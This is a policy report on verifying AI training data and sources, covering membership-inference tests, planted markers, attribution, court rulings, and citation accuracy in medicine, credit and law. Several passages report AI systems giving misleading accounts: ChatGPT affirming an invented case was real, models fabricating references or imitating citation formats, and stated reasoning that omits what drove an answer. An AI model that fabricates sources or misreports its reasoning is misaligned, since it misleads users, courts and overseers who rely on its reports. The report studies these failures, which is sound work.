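In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen and colleagues at Stanford describe three fallacies behind current rules. Lawmakers often require information that can't serve their stated goal (the specification gap). For example, California's yes-or-no answer about copyrighted data doesn't tell the illustrator whether a developer used her essays. Lawmakers also assume that companies will report accurately even though hardly anyone can check (the enforcement gap). Finally, they assume that accurate information will change what companies do (the impact gap).

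American nutrition labels, a common model for AI disclosure, show how wide the enforcement gap can be. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their content of vitamins A and C. Regulators later gave up random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. A laboratory can at least measure the vitamins in a carton of juice. For training data, the possible checks depend on the claim:

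| What someone wants to know | Least disclosure needed | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the data include personal information | A yes or no, and how the company collected the data | A regulator with access to the data, or one acting on complaints |
| Whether a particular work was used | An answer about that work | Only someone with access to the data |
| Whether the company licensed everything | Licensing details | Mostly rights holders who complain |
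| Whether exam questions leaked into the data | An answer about those questions | Someone with the data; the model's scores may give hints |
| Whether data workers were paid fairly | Details of their pay | Not customers; a regulator could take complaints |

Companies also have a reason to be vague. According to Shen and colleagues, the civil penalty under California's Unfair Competition Law is at most $2,500 per violation, but a frank disclosure could give a copyright owner evidence for a much larger claim.

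An incomplete answer is harder to expose than a false one, because outsiders can only test for documents they have reason to suspect are in the data. The illustrator, for example, can test a company's denial that it used her essays.

### How a membership test works

A membership test tries to establish from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Training on a text makes its tokens more probable, so the simplest test averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the text's n tokens:

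score = [log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(yₙ)] / n

If the score is above some threshold, the tester concludes that the text was in the data. But some text is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it. A standard copyright notice that the illustrator typed yesterday would probably score higher than an essay full of unusual imagery, even if the model had trained on the essay. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason simple tests produce so many false positives. Testers usually correct for this by subtracting the score that the same text gets from a reference model that never trained on it.

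Some early tests seemed to work well because researchers often took the "seen" texts from before a model's cut-off date and the "unseen" ones from after it. The two groups therefore also differed in subject and style, and a program could separate them partly by detecting references to recent events. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which simple programs that never used the model did better than the published tests on several of these collections of texts.

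Banaei and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing at random which documents to include in a model's training data. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, for which Ai2 has released the training data and the order in which it was used. The researchers repeated a late stage of training, covering 50 billion tokens, and swapped in their own documents. These came from 7,814 pairs, nearly all real texts, matched for source, length and how well the model already predicted them. The researchers randomly picked one document from each pair to include in the training data. They compared the resulting model with Ai2's original, which was trained on the same data apart from the swaps.

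Seeing a new document once made each of its tokens about 2.2% more probable on average, compared with its partner. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so training leaves a trace. But the gains varied so much between documents that they seldom showed whether the model had seen a particular one. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen documents, the main test caught 3.8% of those the model had seen. A refined version, which accounts for the noise in each document's score, caught 8.8%.

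Without a reference model, no test caught more than 1.6%. The best test ranked a seen document above an unseen one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Texts are easier to detect if they are of certain types or are repeated. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each type of text, the main test detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. The detection rate was 6% for papers inserted once, 14% for those inserted twice, 41% for four times and 79% for eight times, though each figure for repeated papers is based on only about 100 pairs.

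These results come from one small model and one stage of training. Larger models tend to memorise more, which could make detection easier. But outsiders testing a commercial model will not have a reference as close as Ai2's, and the company may reveal no token probabilities.

### What a positive result is worth

How much a positive result proves depends on how many of the tested documents were in the training data to begin with. The table applies the 3.8% detection rate and the 1% false-positive rate to 10,000 documents:

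| Documents really in the data | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 1 | 100 | 0.8% |
| 500 | 19 | 95 | 17% |
| 5,000 | 190 | 50 | 79% |

A company that screened the web this way for texts it might owe money for would mostly flag texts it had never used. The illustrator is in a better position if her server logs show that the developer's crawler copied her website. If the logs alone make it 50% likely that the developer trained on an essay, a positive test raises the probability to 79%. That might persuade a civil court, but only because the logs had already raised the probability to 50%. A negative result would barely change the probability, because the test misses 96% of the documents that were in the data. For the same reason, a developer can't use a negative result to show that it didn't train on a text.

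A positive result may also come from a different copy. According to *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026), these tests can't distinguish training on one exact record from training on near-duplicates of it, so a positive score doesn't prove an individual copyright claim. If a fan had reposted an essay with small changes, the illustrator's own page might never have been in the data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes the reverse problem, where a lightly reworded text can keep its content but no longer match the original.

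Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, asked whether membership inference tests would be reliable in a dispute where the developer had a motive to hide what it used. They fine-tuned models on reworded texts and then tested for the originals. The rewording weakened the tests, although the models kept the underlying knowledge. Some signal remained in certain cases, but they concluded that membership tests are not sufficient evidence on their own in a copyright case.

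### Testing a whole collection

The variation that hides a single document partly averages out over many. Banaei and colleagues calculated how many matched pairs a tester would need for an 80% chance of detecting that a model had trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

| Reference model | Seen document ranked above unseen one | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2's original, identical apart from the swaps | 77% | 13 |
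| Same data in a different random order | 75% | 14 |
| The model as it was before this training stage | 60% | 87 |

A court might not accept a 5% risk of wrongly accusing a company. By the same approximation, cutting the risk to 0.1% would take about 31 pairs with the best reference and roughly 220 with the weakest.

The illustrator has sixty essays, but she also needs a comparable unpublished text for each one. Abandoned drafts might work if they are as polished as the essays she chose to publish. If the two groups differ, the test can give badly wrong results. In the experiment, training the model on some scientific papers raised the probability it assigned to other papers, and this effect was larger than the effect of training on a paper itself. When the researchers compared 13 papers with StackExchange posts, none of which the model had trained on, the test wrongly identified the papers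 as training data more than 99.9% of the time, and a larger collection doesn't correct this kind of error.

### Planting a marker before publication

An author who plans ahead can create the random comparison herself. The illustrator could generate 1,000 nonsense phrases of the same form, such as "the heron keeps a violet ladder", pick one at random, hide it in her essays and keep the other 999 private. A model that was not trained on the published phrase would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it a higher probability than all the others. She needs no reference model, and nobody can object that the published phrase was easier to predict than the private ones, because she picked it at random.

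Shen and colleagues describe such markers, often called canaries, as a way to avoid the vagueness of membership tests. The marker has to survive the developer's data cleaning and any later changes to the model, and leave a strong enough trace to detect. Markers also can't help with essays that a crawler copied before she added them.

*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes a system called SIGIL that hides markers readers shouldn't notice. In one configuration, with a model of 7 billion parameters and a 1% false-positive rate, a positive result was 73 times as likely if the text had been in the training data as if it had not. The corresponding ratio for the main test on OLMo 2 1B is 3.8. But SIGIL's figure comes from simulated trials based on assumptions from earlier studies of membership tests. The researchers have not yet tried SIGIL on real language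 models, or on services that return text without probabilities.

### Estimating influence from outside

A successful marker shows that a developer used the essays, but not that the essays influenced any answer. Attribution methods can estimate that influence, but they normally need the model's settings. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid needing those settings by training a stand-in model on the same data and computing the influence scores on it.

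This worked fairly well when the stand-in belonged to the same architecture family as the original, meaning it had the same general design, even if the two differed in size. When the researchers had to guess the family, the scores didn't match, even if they trained the stand-in to imitate the original's answers. Untrained models also gave informative scores, and using them would save most of the cost.

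An outsider could probably guess the right model family for most chatbots, since most are transformers. The main obstacle is that all these methods assume the outsider has the training data. Scores from a stand-in model may also be a poor guide to the model in dispute. The researchers note that the usual accuracy measure can't assess attribution for a specific trained model, and Lee and colleagues found that rankings of single passages barely agreed when only the random seed differed. A stand-in could therefore be more useful for estimating the influence of a broad category of data than the influence of a single essay.

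### Proving what went into training

A developer could also record its training in a form that others can verify. Shen and colleagues outline several research directions, including one in which the developer publishes a short code, called a commitment, before training begins. The code is computed from the whole dataset and would change if anyone altered a single character. The developer later issues a mathematical proof that every training step used only data consistent with that code. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data.

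Another approach uses an enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip. The data stay locked until the chip certifies which program is about to run on them. A third approach uses encryption that lets a program compute on data without decrypting them.

Checking logs would be simpler. Banaei and colleagues reconstructed the order of 12.2 million chunks of OLMo's training data because Ai2 had published the data and the random seed. The model was also saved 24 times during each training run. An auditor with such records could start from one saved version, train on the logged data up to the next, and check that the result matches. Repeating one interval would take about 4% of the computation for that stage, and repeating them all would take as much as the whole stage. Results can differ slightly between machines, so the auditor would have to tolerate small discrepancies, which might give a dishonest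 developer room to cheat. *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think*, a paper that Shen and colleagues cite, discusses weaknesses in this kind of check.

They don't estimate the cost of the cryptographic methods, but they list making them faster as a research problem, which suggests that full proofs are still impractical for large models. The methods also require exact copies. If a crawler had stripped the headings from an essay, the code computed from the illustrator's own copy would not match the one computed from the developer's. Such a proof shows which files the developer used, but not where it got them or whether its public summary describes them fairly.

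### What courts can find out

A court can order a developer to let outsiders inspect its training data. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case that began in 2023, a US district court allowed rights holders to do this. Inspection avoids the statistical problems of membership tests because inspectors can look for the text itself. Shen and colleagues warn that a non-technical inspector might run only a word-for-word search and miss reworded copies. Inspectors' findings could therefore depend on whether they may bring better search software. Inspection would also supply the training data that a stand-in model needs.

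Technical tests have mattered less so far. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US judge ruled in 2025 that training on books did not infringe copyright. Ertan and colleagues point out that the decision relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of how the model behaved.

The Munich Regional Court examined a model's behaviour in GEMA v. OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued over the lyrics of nine songs. The judgment of 11 November, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records that OpenAI did not dispute having trained on the lyrics, so the court did not need a membership test. It had to decide whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics, which OpenAI denied.

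GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, with web search turned off. The replies were clearly recognisable versions of the originals. The court held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the resemblance to be chance, and inferred that the models contained them. GEMA did not have to show where in the models' parameters each song was.

OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the output. To illustrate this, it submitted a thirteen-part riddle whose answers together gave lines from two of the songs. One part asked for six times six and another for the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. The court thought the riddle helped GEMA, because having to spell out the words one by one is quite different from simply asking for the lyrics.

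The judgment also mentions that when the training data are unknown, one can measure how certain a model is of each word it writes. This is similar to a membership test, and the judges did not have to rely on it. Without an admission, a rights holder could still argue that a long enough copy proves the text was in the data. That argument would help the writers of famous songs more than the illustrator, whose essays a model is unlikely to reproduce word for word.

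The ruling is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The lower court has since taken the same approach in a judgment of 31 July 2026 against the music generator Suno (LG München I, 2026). According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court again held that a model copies a work if the original can be extracted from it, contradicting a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

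### What an accurate summary leaves out

Verifying a summary would not close the impact gap. If every developer trains on most of the web, a customer who objects has no alternative. Companies can also over-report to be safe. After American law began to require sesame on allergen labels, more products listed it as an ingredient, because including it carried less risk than leaving it out. A developer similarly risks little by declaring, as OpenAI does in California, that its data "may be protected by copyright".

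Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even a detailed list would show what is in a dataset but not why. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, and outsiders don't know how these find and prioritise new pages. Earlier research suggests that the way a crawler does this can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites run by institutions. If the illustrator's essays are missing from the data, she can't tell whether the crawler never reached them, a quality filter removed them, or someone decided to leave out personal websites. Orr adds that developers make many of these choices ad hoc, and that documentation written afterwards makes them look like an orderly plan that nobody could have contested.

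A company's reasons for its data choices are harder to verify than the contents of the data, because the company can write a plausible rationale afterward. But some of what Orr wants to know is in the software. Shen and colleagues suggest that regulators could check claims about data quality by reading the code that processes the data. The same kind of inspection could show which filter would have removed the illustrator's essays.

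## How does feasibility differ from one field of use to another?

A bank that refuses someone a loan can usually work out with simple arithmetic which entry in her file counted against her. A songwriter who wants royalties from an AI music generator has to know how much her songs shaped a new one, and researchers have tested the methods for estimating this mainly on small models. In medicine, credit, public administration and law, the rules mostly require support for a statement or an account of the run-time inputs, and hardly ever an account of what a particular training document contributed.

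### Can a doctor review the basis of the advice?

Under US law, some software that helps doctors make decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One of the four conditions for the exemption is that the software lets a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this condition in non-binding guidance, which it revised on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found that the revision keeps many of the FDA's existing policies.

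The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes two products that don't meet this condition. One lists follow-up options after a mammogram. It doesn't show the doctor which details it took from the patient's record or which of them most influenced the list. It also gives too little information about the 100,000 cases behind it, such as their spread across clinics, ethnic groups and levels of breast density. The other product ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It shows which patient details it used, but it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

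The doctor in the depression example lacks support for the ranking. In the mammogram example, the doctor can't see what the patient's details contributed and has only a vague description of the dataset. The FDA doesn't ask in either case which training cases produced the patient's list.

A developer could meet most of these demands with an LLM that works from retrieved guidelines. The software can save the patient's details and the guidelines, show the doctor the relevant passages, and use removal tests to find which details affected the recommendation. The developer would find it harder to describe the training data well enough for a doctor to judge whether they represent the doctor's own patients. A hospital that rents a general-purpose model may know little about its training data beyond what is in its developer's public summary. The FDA accepts other approaches that let a doctor review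 the basis of a recommendation, so the developer might rely more on results from testing the system on similar patients.

The clinic's ibuprofen chatbot wouldn't qualify for the exemption, however well it cited its leaflet, because it advises a patient. Such software meets the legal definition of a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some products. If the same system warned a doctor instead, it would resemble the drug interaction alerts, based on approved labels or peer-reviewed sources, that the FDA lists as an example of exempt software. The exemption also excludes software for urgent decisions, such as how to treat a suspected stroke, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the evidence.

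Failing the condition leaves software under the FDA's oversight as a device rather than making it illegal. That oversight doesn't guarantee strong evidence. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that randomised clinical trials supported fewer than 2% of the AI devices the FDA had cleared.

### The end of federal "source attributes"

Since January 2025, another US rule has required certified health-record software to provide 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool it offers, such as an alert for sepsis. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about the rule, these attributes cover who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and what its known risks are. This is dataset-level disclosure with added information about testing. It is the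 same for every patient, so despite the name, the attributes don't identify the sources of a particular alert.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, issued a final rule in October 2026 that removes the requirement. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, confirms that the change takes effect on 28 December 2026. The same rule ends the duty to apply risk management to these tools.

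According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care and that compliance costs discouraged investment. ONC also regarded the safety of algorithms as a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. When ONC first proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

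A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the information was mainly useful to the hospital teams that choose, buy and monitor software. This answers ONC's first argument fairly well, because a doctor on shift shouldn't be the one to investigate a training set. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts, but a small hospital may have less power to demand them than a federal regulator had.

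The FDA's condition preserves part of what ONC is dropping, because a developer who wants the exemption from device regulation still has a reason to describe the software's data and testing to doctors. But the FDA's guidance is only a recommendation, and it doesn't give hospitals a standard list for comparing products.

### Do medical citations support the claims?

A citation can help a doctor review the basis of an answer only if it supports what the answer says. Researchers at Stanford built a program called SourceCheckup to test this automatically. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, the program writes questions like those people ask on medical forums and collects a model's answers and sources. It then splits each answer into statements and checks them against the sources. In an early version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024),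 its judgments matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used SourceCheckup to test seven models on 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported. In the 2024 version of the paper, models without web access gave working web addresses only 40% to 70% of the time, a problem that web search solved.

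A supporting source isn't always enough for a medical decision either. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the person and the decision. A leaflet might correctly state a safe dose of paracetamol for most adults and still be the wrong source for a patient with liver disease. Software can answer the first question by opening a link, and a model can attempt the second by comparing texts. Answering the third also requires the patient's record and medical judgement.

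Newer models can still give unreliable references when their answers are accurate. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 scored higher than the average senior trainee on an orthopaedic exam, yet invented or misrepresented a third of its references. Faulty references appeared with both right and wrong answers, so a trainee couldn't take a correct answer as a sign that the references were sound.

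One remedy is to show the exact words that support each claim, so that a doctor doesn't have to search a long guideline. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models on this task, using four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model received the same retrieved sections for 222 questions and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Software checked the quotations against the guidelines, and another model judged whether they supported every part of the claim. These are the results for six of the models:

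| Model | Claims with an accurate quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

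Claude Opus 5 quoted the guidelines accurately but often chose quotations that supported only part of a claim. For example, it might write that ibuprofen nearly doubles the risk of bleeding for patients on warfarin and that they should ask a doctor before taking it, but quote only a sentence about the risk. The advice would then be unsupported, even if the next sentence of the guideline recommended asking a doctor.

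The last column shows how much of this can be repaired. The researchers searched the sections each model had read and found quotations that fully supported many of the remaining claims. A hospital could add a similar search to its software without retraining the model. The results may be better than a hospital would get in practice. The researchers had a model write the questions from the guidelines, so the collection contained relevant material for each one.

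How a developer trains the model also matters. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), models trained with rewards only for correct final answers had the highest rates of medical claims that either had no citation or weren't supported by any they had, up to 31.8%. Two small general-purpose models with ordinary retrieval had rates of 18.8% and 20.5%. The researchers think the rewarded models learned to imitate the format of citations while answering from their training. The rates measure only whether citations support the claims, so they can't establish where the claims came from.

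### What a refused borrower can find out

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that turns down a consumer must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Telling her that her score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, so the lender can't invent a plausible explanation afterwards.

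The commentary also describes ways to find the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose a bank requires 600 points and a baker who wants a loan for a new oven scores 570. With invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

| Factor | The baker's points | Average of applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
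| Missed payments | 110 | 165 | 55 |
| Length of credit history | 120 | 150 | 30 |
| Income | 150 | 160 | 10 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 190 | 130 | None |
| *Total* | *570* | *605* | |

The bank would name missed payments first and the baker's short credit history second. If the record of missed payments came from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the bank to name the bureau. The baker can then get a free copy of her report and dispute any mistakes. The law here requires the bank to trace a run-time input to its source, which is easy because the bank knows where it bought the report.

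If the bank used an LLM to assess the application, it might have no points to compare. It could instead run removal tests on her file, as the clinic could with its chatbot's prompt. Asking the model for its reasons and passing them on would be risky, because a model's written reasoning can omit whatever determined its answer.

Overlapping entries would cause the same problem as duplicate leaflets, so the bank would have to test related entries together, such as a missed payment and a debt collector's note about it. It should also test realistic changes, because a file with no income might produce a refusal for a different reason.

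The baker has little use for a list of the past loans that trained the model. Those loans determined how heavily a missed payment counts, but the list wouldn't tell her which entry to correct. A regulator might need information about the loans if the model seemed to treat women or members of an ethnic minority unfairly. To investigate, the regulator would compare outcomes across many applicants rather than trace one refusal to one old loan.

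### Explanations of automated decisions in the EU

The EU Court of Justice took a similar approach on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such a decision. The court held that the customer had a right to learn how their personal data had actually been used to reach the result.

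Sending the customer a complex formula would not be enough, because it would not be intelligible. The court suggested that a company might instead explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. The bank could tell the baker that she would have passed with an average record of payments, because her total would have been 625. This is a statement about contribution, but the input is an entry in her own file, and the bank can test the statement by recalculating the score.

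The court also limited companies' ability to use trade secrets as a reason not to explain their scoring methods. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests of both sides.

The EU's AI Act adds rules for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many that assess creditworthiness or decide who qualifies for public benefits. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate. Under Article 86, a person significantly harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The request goes to the organisation that used the system, such as the bank or benefits office, not to the developer of the model.

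Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the chapter that contains Article 12 and the definition of high-risk systems. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed that the high-risk rules on credit and public benefits would apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in another chapter, but people can hardly use it until the definition of high-risk systems applies. The GDPR right in the Austrian case doesn't depend on this timetable.

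Article 12 doesn't require a bank to save everything it gives the model. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the database searched and the input data that led to a match. For other high-risk systems, the log must help people spot risks and monitor how the system works, and companies must generally keep it for at least six months. A bank could perhaps comply with a log that records when the model ran but omits the text it received, though that would be of little help to the baker.

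### Benefits, permits and medical coverage

A public authority usually has to show which facts it relied on and which rule it applied. Suppose a benefits office uses an LLM to summarise a claimant's file, and the model writes that she has €12,000 in savings. She needs to see the bank statement behind that figure and the rule that sets the savings limit. The office can supply both from its own records. If the statement belongs to somebody else with the same name, she can point out the mistake without knowing how the model was trained.

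Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, is testing AI systems that review requests for treatment in six states. Nonalgorithmic describes government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers raised the approval rate to 84% by approving more than half of the requests that the AI had not.

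A doctor whose request the AI delayed would need to know which coverage rule it applied and what was missing from the patient's file. The Texas figures can't provide that, but they show that Medicare's records can reveal a pattern of mistakes even when nobody has traced each one. The pattern matters here because the companies that run the systems are paid partly from the savings on denied treatment.

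### Court filings and invented cases

Lawyers can check an AI system's sources relatively easily because published judgments have names, dates and reference numbers that can be looked up in databases. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already requires lawyers to make reasonable inquiries before they rely on a legal argument. The court needs to know whether the cited judgment exists and supports the argument, regardless of whether the model learned the argument from that judgment or from another text.

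Courts have placed the duty to check on the lawyers who use AI, not on the companies that make it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed invented cases from ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had answered yes. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a claim in which 18 of the 45 cited cases didn't exist. The court warned that lawyers who file false material could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a referral to the police.

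A search for the case name won't catch every error. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were invented. Many of the cases were real, but software could have caught the invented quotations by searching each judgment for the quoted words. It is much harder to check whether a genuine quotation supports the lawyer's argument, since the passage might summarise the losing side's view or a later court might have overruled the decision.

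Specialist tools that retrieve real judgments invent fewer cases but do not remove this problem. Stanford researchers tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and found false or unsupported statements in 17% to 33% of answers. Those products have since changed, but *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a study of commercial research agents, still found that answers can contain factual errors even when their links work and lead to relevant pages. It names law, medicine and finance as fields where such errors can do real harm.

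### Paying musicians and artists by contribution

In music and image generation, some licensing schemes try to measure the contribution of training data. STIM, which collects royalties for Swedish songwriters, launched a licence for AI companies in September 2025. It requires them to use outside attribution software, initially from Sureel, so that payments can reflect which songs influenced an output. Bria, which trains image generators on licensed pictures, pays the owners according to the pictures' estimated influence.

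Software can calculate such a share in two main ways. The first is to compare a generated song with the training songs and give more money to those that sound most like it. This takes relatively little computing, but it measures resemblance rather than contribution. A song might resemble hundreds of others because they all use the same four chords, and someone could try to earn more by uploading many slight variations of one track. The second way is to estimate each song's contribution with methods like influence functions, which is closer to what the songwriter wants to know but takes more computing.

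A royalty scheme for songwriters has to turn influence scores into payments. Suppose the influence of all the training songs on a new track adds up to 1. Three songs score 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and the remaining 0.90 is spread thinly over a million others. If the scheme divides the royalty among the top three in proportion to their scores, they receive 60%, 30% and 10% of it, although together they account for only a tenth of the influence. If the scheme pays everyone in proportion, most songwriters get less than it costs to send the payment.

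Researchers have tested some of these estimates, though not at the scale of commercial products. In 2024 Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues trained an image generator on about 118,000 captioned photographs. They made the model "unlearn" one of its own pictures and looked for the training photographs it also forgot. They then deleted those photographs and retrained the model from scratch. The new model was less able to reproduce the picture, which is good evidence that the deleted photographs had contributed to it as a group, but doesn't show how much each one contributed.

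Woosung Choi and colleagues at Sony AI applied a similar method to a music generator in 2025. They checked whether the scores stayed consistent under different settings and compared them with scores based on resemblance. Consistency is useful, but a method can give the same wrong answer every time. A company that pays royalties this way could run Wang's deletion test on a smaller version of its model and publish the results. There is little public evidence of this kind for the commercial schemes.

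Other companies pay for training data without tracing outputs. Shutterstock's fund pays contributors partly according to how much of their work is in the datasets it sells. Adobe has paid photographers bonuses based on how many pictures they supplied and how often customers licensed them. A songwriter might find such a formula crude, but she could check the result against upload and sales records, unlike an influence score that only the AI company can calculate.

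The illustrator whose heron drawing is on the art-sharing site may get nothing from these schemes, because they generally cover only works that someone has supplied or licensed. If a picture closely resembles her heron, she may do better by claiming that it was copied.

### When there may be no single source

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a speech for his sister's wedding, giving her name and mentioning that she keeps bees. The chatbot writes one that includes a joke about honey. The sister's name and the bees come from his prompt, which the company can log. If the joke was copied word for word from the training data, a search of that data might find it. The rest of the speech was probably influenced slightly by thousands of other speeches, so it would be misleading to name any one of them as the source.

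A user can check much of a model's reasoning, such as a slope calculation that seems to draw a little on many documents, without knowing which documents the model learned from.

A rule that required a source for every sentence would therefore encourage companies to find sources after the text was written. For the wedding speech, the software could search the web for another joke about honey and add a link. The link wouldn't help the guests, and the author of the linked joke might get credit or blame for something that had no effect on the speech. The same conversation can still contain claims that need support. If the man asks how many bees live in a hive, for example, a link to a reliable page would be useful.

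### Links, methods and gaps by field

The table also includes news search, where audits have found many missing or wrong links, and programming, where GitHub matches suggestions against public code.

| Field | What law or practice asks for | Link that would satisfy it | Method | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A basis that a health professional can review | Support, plus the contribution of the patient's details | Quotations from guidelines; saved inputs; removal tests | Quotations often support only part of a claim; little is known about general-purpose models' training data |
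| Credit | Specific reasons for a refusal | Contribution of the applicant's data | Comparing points; changing entries and scoring again | Overlapping entries; an LLM's stated reasons may be false |
| Public decisions | The facts and rules behind a decision | Support, plus the contribution of the person's data | Case files; logs; recalculation | EU high-risk rules are delayed, and logs may omit the full input |
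| Law | Real authorities that support the argument | Support | Looking up cases and quotations, then reading them | Software can't reliably judge whether a real case supports an argument |
| News search | Accurate links to publishers | Support, and perhaps the contribution of fetched pages | Logs of fetched pages; citation checks | Missing and wrong links; no agreed test of contribution |
| Programming | Compliance with the licences of copied code | Match | Searching an index of public code | Reworked code and private sources |
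| Music and images | Payment for influence, under some licences | Contribution of training works | Influence estimates; resemblance as a cheaper substitute | Little public testing at commercial scale |
| Conversation, creative writing and reasoning | Usually nothing for the output as a whole | Support for factual claims; a match for copied passages | Retrieval; text search; checking the steps | There may be no single source to name |

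## Which objections to a traceability duty hold up?

Opponents of traceability rules argue that tracing is impossible, ruinously expensive or harmful to users. Whether they are right usually depends on which link between input and output a rule requires.

### Contributions too small to trace

When Japan's code was still a draft, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, objected that nobody can attribute a model's output to its sources. It argued that a model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of material and that any one item's contribution is "minimal and non-traceable" (CCIA, 2026).

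This objection is mostly right for the original training of a large commercial model. Even OpenAttribution, which builds attribution tools and wants stricter rules, said in its submission to the CMA that attribution is straightforward for retrieved pages but "not currently feasible at production scale for training".

But a minimal contribution can still be traceable. One page about ibuprofen may have almost no effect on a model, yet a text search will find it if the chatbot repeats a sentence from that page. Some contributions are also more than minimal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could hardly have reproduced most of a Harry Potter novel unless copies of the book had strongly affected its settings. A page can also support an answer without having contributed to it.

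Hardinges and Bejan answer arguments like CCIA's by saying that AI systems can credit their sources, "not perfectly, and not always, but enough and improving". Their case centres on retrieval, so the two sides are partly discussing different components of the same product. CCIA says that models do not store or retrieve source materials as separate records. That is true of the model itself, but when a chatbot searches the web, the software around the model retrieves pages.

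Japan's code doesn't require anyone to measure contributions. The café owner who asks about a heron drawing gets the result of a web address lookup. CCIA acknowledges this limit but adds that answering many individual requests would still be a substantial burden. The final code partly meets this objection by letting companies charge fees and limit the number of requests.

### What a log of addresses proves

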